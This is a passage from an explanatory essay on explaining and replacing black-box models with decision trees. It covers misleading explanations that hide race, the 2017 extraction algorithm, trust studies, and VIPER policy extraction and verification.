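All the explanations had nearly the same fidelity, so fidelity cannot account for the differences in trust. The reasons students wrote down mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but the differences in trust appeared anyway. Each percentage comes from only about ten people, so the difference between 70% and 88% means little, though the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss as chance.

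Lakkaraju and Bastani designed these explanations to mislead. An algorithm that only maximises fidelity isn't designed to hide race, but it may still leave race out if another feature works equally well.

### Would the 2017 algorithm make this mistake?

Neither 2017 paper covers the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, and Lakkaraju and Bastani do not apply the tree-extraction algorithm to it. The answer below is calculated from the algorithm's formulas, not measured in an experiment.

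CART cannot identify which feature the black box uses, because it trains only on real inputs, in which the two features are identical. Tests on them have the same gain, so it picks one arbitrarily. The 2017 algorithm also uses artificial inputs, which can break the correlation. Suppose it fits a single axis-aligned Gaussian to the data. It then draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ independently, so they have opposite signs in half of the artificial inputs. The black box labels half of all inputs 1, so the impurity at the top of the tree is 0.5. Testing $x_2$ at zero separates the labels perfectly and gains 0.5, while testing $x_1$ leaves both sides evenly mixed and gains nothing. The algorithm therefore chooses $x_2$, the feature the black box uses.

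This protection weakens as the mixture fits the data better. With two equally weighted components centred at (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8) and a standard deviation of 0.6, the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ agree in 83% of samples, and a test of $x_1$ gains about 0.22. With many components along the diagonal and a standard deviation of 0.1, the signs agree in about 95% of samples, and the gain rises to about 0.41. A test of $x_2$ gains 0.5 in both cases, so the gap between the two tests narrows and the algorithm needs more samples to choose correctly.

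Yes/no features are more worrying. If two diagnoses always occur together, a mixture can reproduce the pattern with only two components, one for patients with both diagnoses and one for patients with neither. No artificial patient then has just one of them, so the two diagnoses tie as possible splits, as they do in CART. This could matter for the diabetes model, which relies heavily on diagnoses.

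Unrealistic inputs therefore help the algorithm tell correlated features apart. More expressive input distributions would make the artificial patients more realistic but could remove this benefit.

Checking fidelity on real data doesn't help, because a tree that uses $x_1$ and a tree that uses $x_2$ both score 100%. A data scientist can find out which feature the black box uses by changing one feature at a time and running the black box again. This test would be sensible for every important feature in an extracted tree, and for any sensitive feature that is missing from it.

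### Replies to the objection

One remedy Lakkaraju and Bastani propose is to let people query the black box instead of giving them a single explanation. They tested this with the six law students who had not taken part in the main study. The students explored different explanations of the bail model using MUSE, an earlier method that can show, for example, how a model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The group is tiny, and the approach works only if people think to ask about the right features.

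Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, look for an explanation that stays close to the black box even under the worst of a set of small changes to the inputs. If the black box uses $x_2$, an explanation that uses $x_1$ instead fails this test, because changing $x_1$ alone can change the explanation's output but not the black box's. They prove that if the average worst-case error is at most $\epsilon$, then the effects of a small change to any single feature on the explanation and on the black box differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.

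Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method by building explanations on one group, such as defendants from one state, and measuring fidelity on another. The fidelity of the robust explanations fell by 0 to 7%, compared with 21 to 23% for MUSE. But a smaller drop did not always mean much higher fidelity on the new group. On the bail data, a single robust decision set fell from 0.64 to 0.61, while MUSE fell from 0.75 to 0.59. A version with several decision sets fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Lakkaraju and colleagues did not test extracted trees. They suggest that two other methods held up better than MUSE because those methods also use altered inputs, so active sampling may give the trees some robustness too.

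By 2020, Bastani no longer considered high fidelity on the original data sufficient. But he did not adopt Rudin's position. Both 2020 papers say that complex models typically perform better than readable ones, so it is often desirable to use a complex model and explain it afterwards.

Philosophers of science reply differently, arguing that an explanation can be false in some respects and still provide understanding. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, yet it helps people understand how gases behave. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, answers Rudin along these lines, noting that scientists commonly use idealisations, or intentional distortions, and that science has not historically required strict truth. This is a good answer to the complaint that explanations must be wrong, but it is less convincing when features are correlated. Physicists know what the gas law leaves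 out and roughly when it fails, but someone reading a tree that uses $x_1$ has no way to know that the black box uses $x_2$.

### Recent evidence on trust

Newer studies confirm that explanations can increase trust in models that do not deserve it. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and everyone else will pass. Its 93.7% accuracy sounds impressive but is lower than the 94.8% from predicting that everyone passes. They showed 83 people the model's predictions with varying amounts of accurate but unhelpful detail, such as the model's accuracy and charts of each candidate's features. People who saw the most detail agreed with the model 83% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Nobody worked out how the model made its decisions.

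People could not tell from any of that detail which features the model used. A decision tree with two tests, one for race and one for gender, would reproduce the model exactly and make the discrimination obvious.

Explanations that do show how features affect predictions can make people more suspicious. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025) ran studies with 818 non-experts, using charts that explain individual predictions. The better people understood a biased model, the less they trusted it, mainly because they noticed the bias. But changing the charts to make the bias harder to see could raise trust without making the model any fairer. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin also found that altered explanations can sway people's decisions and that people generally do not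 notice anything wrong.

The problem extends to explanations written by language models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures false trust as the share of answers that users judge correct but that are wrong. Users accepted more answers when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. False trust was lowest when the explanation gave arguments both for and against an answer. An extracted tree normally comes without arguments against it, so a data scientist has to look for them by querying the black box.

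## From explaining a policy to replacing it with a tree

An extracted tree can also replace the model it came from. If the tree can balance the pole on the cart by itself, it doesn't matter whether it describes the original controller accurately. But closely matching a good controller doesn't guarantee that the tree will keep the pole up.

The cart-pole results in *Interpretability via Model Extraction* show that two trees can agree with a controller about equally often but perform very differently when they replace it. Bastani and his coauthors fitted two 31-node trees to a controller that earns the maximum reward of 200. The tree built with artificial inputs agreed with the controller on 86.8% of test states, and the CART tree agreed on 83.8%. When the trees controlled the cart, the first earned 190.0 and the CART tree earned 35.6. Even a seven-node tree that amounts to two tests earned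 152.3.

Three points of agreement cannot account for that gap. A wrong push changes the cart's state at the next step, whereas mislabeling one patient does not affect the next patient. The push can carry the cart into states the controller never visits, for which a tree trained on the controller's own states has no training data. Fidelity also counts every wrong push as one disagreement, though some do more harm than others. The cart can recover from a wrong push while the pole is nearly upright, but a wrong push as the pole starts to fall can end the run.

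The trees were still useful as explanations. Balancing a pole is the same problem if left and right are swapped, so a good controller should treat the two sides alike. But the two-test rule pushes the cart to the right whether a motionless pole leans 0.05 to the right or to the left. Bastani and colleagues think this happened because the pole usually starts by falling to the left in the simulation, so the controller specialised in stopping that. They warn that it may do worse if the pole starts by falling to the right, a risk that its perfect score didn't show.

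### How VIPER builds a tree policy

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) aimed to build decision trees for deployment. They start with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which they call the oracle. The network is a policy, a rule that maps each state of an environment to an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, trains a decision tree to imitate the network and replace it. The main purpose of this policy extraction is verification, which means proving that a policy has some property, such as never letting the pole fall.

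VIPER builds on DAgger, an imitation-learning algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. DAgger runs the student policy, which in VIPER is a tree, and labels the states it reaches with the oracle's actions. A tree fitted only to recordings of the oracle would learn nothing about the states it reaches through its own mistakes.

VIPER also takes into account how much is at stake in each state. It uses the oracle's Q-function, where $Q(s,a)$ is the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the oracle from then on. If $V(s)$ is the total from following the oracle straight away, then

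$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

is the reward lost by taking the worst action in $s$. Each round of VIPER has five steps:

1. Run the current tree in the environment and record the states it visits. (In the first round there is no tree yet, so the oracle runs.)
2. Label each state with the oracle's action.
3. Add the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. Draw a training set from this collection, choosing each state with probability proportional to $w(s)$.
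5. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART.

After the last round, VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in validation.

Suppose there are two actions, worth 10 and 9.5 in one state and 10 and 0 in another. The weights are 0.5 and 10, so VIPER draws the second state 20 times as often. A small tree can get the first state wrong and lose only 0.5. The weight is a cautious measure because it is based on the worst action. If a state has three actions worth 10, 9.9 and 0, its weight is 10, even though a tree that picks the second action loses only 0.1.

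Some training methods produce a network that gives a probability for each action but no Q-function. In that case, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability in place of $Q$. With two actions, a state where the network gives one action a probability of 99% gets a weight of 4.6, and a state where the higher probability is 60% gets 0.4. This treats the network's confidence as a measure of how much the choice of action matters, which may be wrong if the network is confident about choices that hardly matter.

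The 2017 algorithm uses a fixed input distribution, while VIPER's training data change as the tree changes, and a rare state can have a large weight if a mistake there would be disastrous. VIPER also avoids unrealistic inputs because it trains only on states that the environment has produced. But it needs an environment or simulator in which a bad tree can safely fail many times.

### What the performance bound covers

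Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama give an example in which the policy that agrees more with the oracle earns far less reward. An agent starts in a corridor, and a run lasts at most $T$ steps. The oracle walks left, steps down through an exit just before the end, and earns $T$. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle everywhere except at the exit, but earns nothing. Another policy always goes right, so it disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere, but it reaches a smaller reward at the other end and earns just under $T$. Choosing between the two by fidelity would select the policy that always goes left, while a loss based on the Q-function would select the one that always goes right.

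They prove a performance bound for Q-DAgger, the more general algorithm from which they derive VIPER. If $R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy, $\pi^*$ is the oracle and $\hat\pi$ is the best policy from $N$ rounds, then with enough rounds it is very likely that

$$R(\hat\pi) \ge R(\pi^*) - T\varepsilon_N - \tilde{O}(1)$$

Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average training loss that any policy of the chosen kind can achieve, with errors weighted by $w(s)$. The last term stays roughly constant as $T$ grows. The corresponding bound for DAgger multiplies $T\varepsilon_N$ by the most that a single wrong action can reduce the total reward, which may be as large as $T$. Some of the improvement is only apparent, as Bastani and colleagues acknowledge, because the weights in $\varepsilon_N$ already reflect how much errors reduce the reward. The new bound is better when the student is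 accurate in the states where errors would reduce the reward most.

The proof requires a convex loss, and the loss for decision trees is not convex. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the trees VIPER produces, and the evidence for VIPER comes from experiments.

### What the 2018 experiments verified

| Task | Nodes in tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward | Property verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
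| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Robustness at five states |
| Toy Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses, after a repair |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for ten steps |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | None |

The Pong network played from images, but the tree used a short list of numbers, such as the position and velocity of the ball. DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER needed. VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 out of 21, and DAgger needed 3,459.

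Bastani and colleagues had no exact model of Atari Pong, so they could not prove that the tree always wins. Instead, they checked its robustness by computing how far every number in a state can shift before the tree's action changes. Each leaf of a tree covers a box of states, so the check only has to find the nearest box with a different action. This took under three seconds per state. They ran the same check on a neural network with Reluplex, a verification tool from 2017. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

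That comparison covers five states and is old. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) includes newer tools for verifying neural networks, such as α,β-CROWN, so the speed advantage of trees may be smaller today.

Toy Pong replaces the opponent with a wall, and its rules are simple enough to write as linear equations. The 31-node tree had a perfect score over 50 games. The researchers then used Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical constraints, to look for a starting state from which the tree loses. It found one in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it.

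The original network did not lose from that state, so the flaw came from replacing it with a tree. The researchers could not rule out that the network loses from some other state, but they could find and repair the fault in the tree. They did this either by adding a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in the problem region or by making the paddle slightly longer. With either change, Z3 proved, each time in under five seconds, that the tree never loses provided the ball's vertical speed stays above a set minimum.

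### How far the proofs reach

The cart-pole proof is much weaker because it covers only ten steps of a 200-step run and uses a linear approximation of the cart's motion. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) show that such a proof can miss failures. They trained new trees for the standard cart-pole task with VIPER and picked three with nearly perfect scores. All three passed verification for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and the researchers found starting states from which two of them actually fail. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about one chance in 8,000 of revealing the problem.

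Their verifier also uses the boxes in a tree. It takes the box of all possible starting states, cuts it along the tree's thresholds, and applies each leaf's action to its piece. It then repeats this for the resulting states. The number of pieces can grow quickly, and the verifier often runs out of memory before step 200.

Bastani and colleagues named automatic repair as future work in 2018, and König and colleagues have since made progress on it. When the verifier finds a possible failure, they trace it back several steps and start half of the new training runs from there. They tested this on trees trained directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to imitate. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with at least 85.2 for the same amount of retraining without the failures. However, the average score fell from 496 to 423 out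 of 500. On a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps.

These proofs apply to the tree. If the tree is deployed as the policy, its fidelity to the network no longer matters for safety, and the objection that explanations can mislead about a hidden model doesn't arise. Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend VIPER to teams of agents in *MAVIPER*. They judge their trees by how well they perform, because they intend to deploy the trees rather than the networks.

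If the network stays in charge, a proof about the tree guarantees very little. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to carry results over from trees to networks that steer small groups of simulated drones. Their trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions, and they calculated a 0.3% chance of a collision when the trees were in control. In the worst case, every disagreement could cause a collision, so the bound for the network is

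$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

where 200 is the number of steps in a run and 0.021 is the rate of disagreement. A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound says nothing. To prove that the network stays below their 1% safety limit in this way, the tree and the network could disagree on at most 0.0035% of decisions. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks and found a collision rate of 0.2%. That is reassuring, but it is ordinary testing, which can miss rare failures like those in the cart-pole trees.

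### Trees that only a machine can check

Deploying the tree meets only part of Rudin's demand for readable models, because a tree that a computer can verify may be far too large for a person to read. The students in the 2017 user study read a tree with 15 tests, whereas the Pong tree has 384 and the half-cheetah tree has 4,878. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues say in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that VIPER's trees have too many rules to be interpretable, since nobody could work through them by hand.

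The simplest remedy is to limit the tree's size. Milani and colleagues allow at most six tests on any path, and *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) trims trees after extraction, measuring interpretability by the number of leaves. But size is only a rough guide to interpretability, as the 2017 comparison with a rule list showed.

A small tree may also be unable to copy a complicated oracle. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) compared VIPER with a method that searches directly for the small tree with the highest reward. The comparison covered 13 small problems and limited trees to three tests per path. On a scale where random actions score 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, VIPER scored 0.19 on a 12-by-12 grid of ice with holes, and the direct method scored 0.68. The oracle often walked through the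 right side of the grid. VIPER's tree never reached that side but used some of its few leaves to copy the oracle's actions there, which left too few to avoid the holes on its own route.

*SPOT* (2025) calls this an imitation gap, because the best small tree may behave quite differently from the best policy overall. CART's greedy splitting causes a separate loss. On a problem where two tests help only when used together, VIPER scored 0.34 and the direct method scored 1.00.

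The direct method matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 problems when it had two hours to run. But it needs a complete description of the environment, including the probability of every transition. The largest problem, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, had only 2,424 states, and VIPER scored 0.80 on it, compared with 0.43 for the direct method. VIPER needs only a simulator, so it remains the more practical choice for larger tasks.

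*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes VIPER as limited to problems with few features. The half-cheetah result fits that description, since the tree needed thousands of nodes to keep 96% of the network's reward.

### Policies as programs

Kohler and colleagues get smaller trees by allowing tests on the difference between two features, such as the height of the ball minus the height of the paddle. A tree that tests one feature at a time needs many tests to approximate such a comparison. With 64 nodes, their trees matched or beat the neural networks on six of eight Atari games, though they failed to control two of the simulated robots.

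Experiments by Kohler and colleagues also cast doubt on part of the case for VIPER. On the original Atari Pong, trees trained with and without the Q-function weights performed about equally well at the same size, which contradicts the tenfold difference reported in 2018. They suggest several possible reasons, including their use of two-feature tests and poor estimates of the Q-function. The benefit of the weights may therefore depend on the oracle and the type of tree.

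They convert each tree into a short Python program that a person can edit. Their Pong program relied partly on the height of the opponent's paddle, which has a 99.9% correlation with the height of the ball. Policies that use this shortcut tend to fail if the opponent stops moving. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's fixed the problem without retraining, and the program played the normal game as well as before. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the program collected divers but rarely brought them to the surface, because the game gave no reward for doing so. Adding one line to the program raised the share of games in which it saved at least one diver from 18.6% to 98.5%.

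These corrections were possible because the program itself was the policy. If it had only explained a network, editing the program would not have changed the network's behaviour.

A tree converted to Python is still a limited program because it chooses each action from the current state alone. It cannot keep track of which stage of a manoeuvre it has reached unless the state includes that information. In *Synthesizing programmatic policies that inductively generalize* (2020), Bastani, Jeevana Priya Inala, Zenna Tavares and Armando Solar-Lezama learned richer programs in the form of small state machines, which can repeat a behaviour as many times as a task requires, even if the training tasks needed fewer repetitions. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) argues that standard tests understate this advantage.
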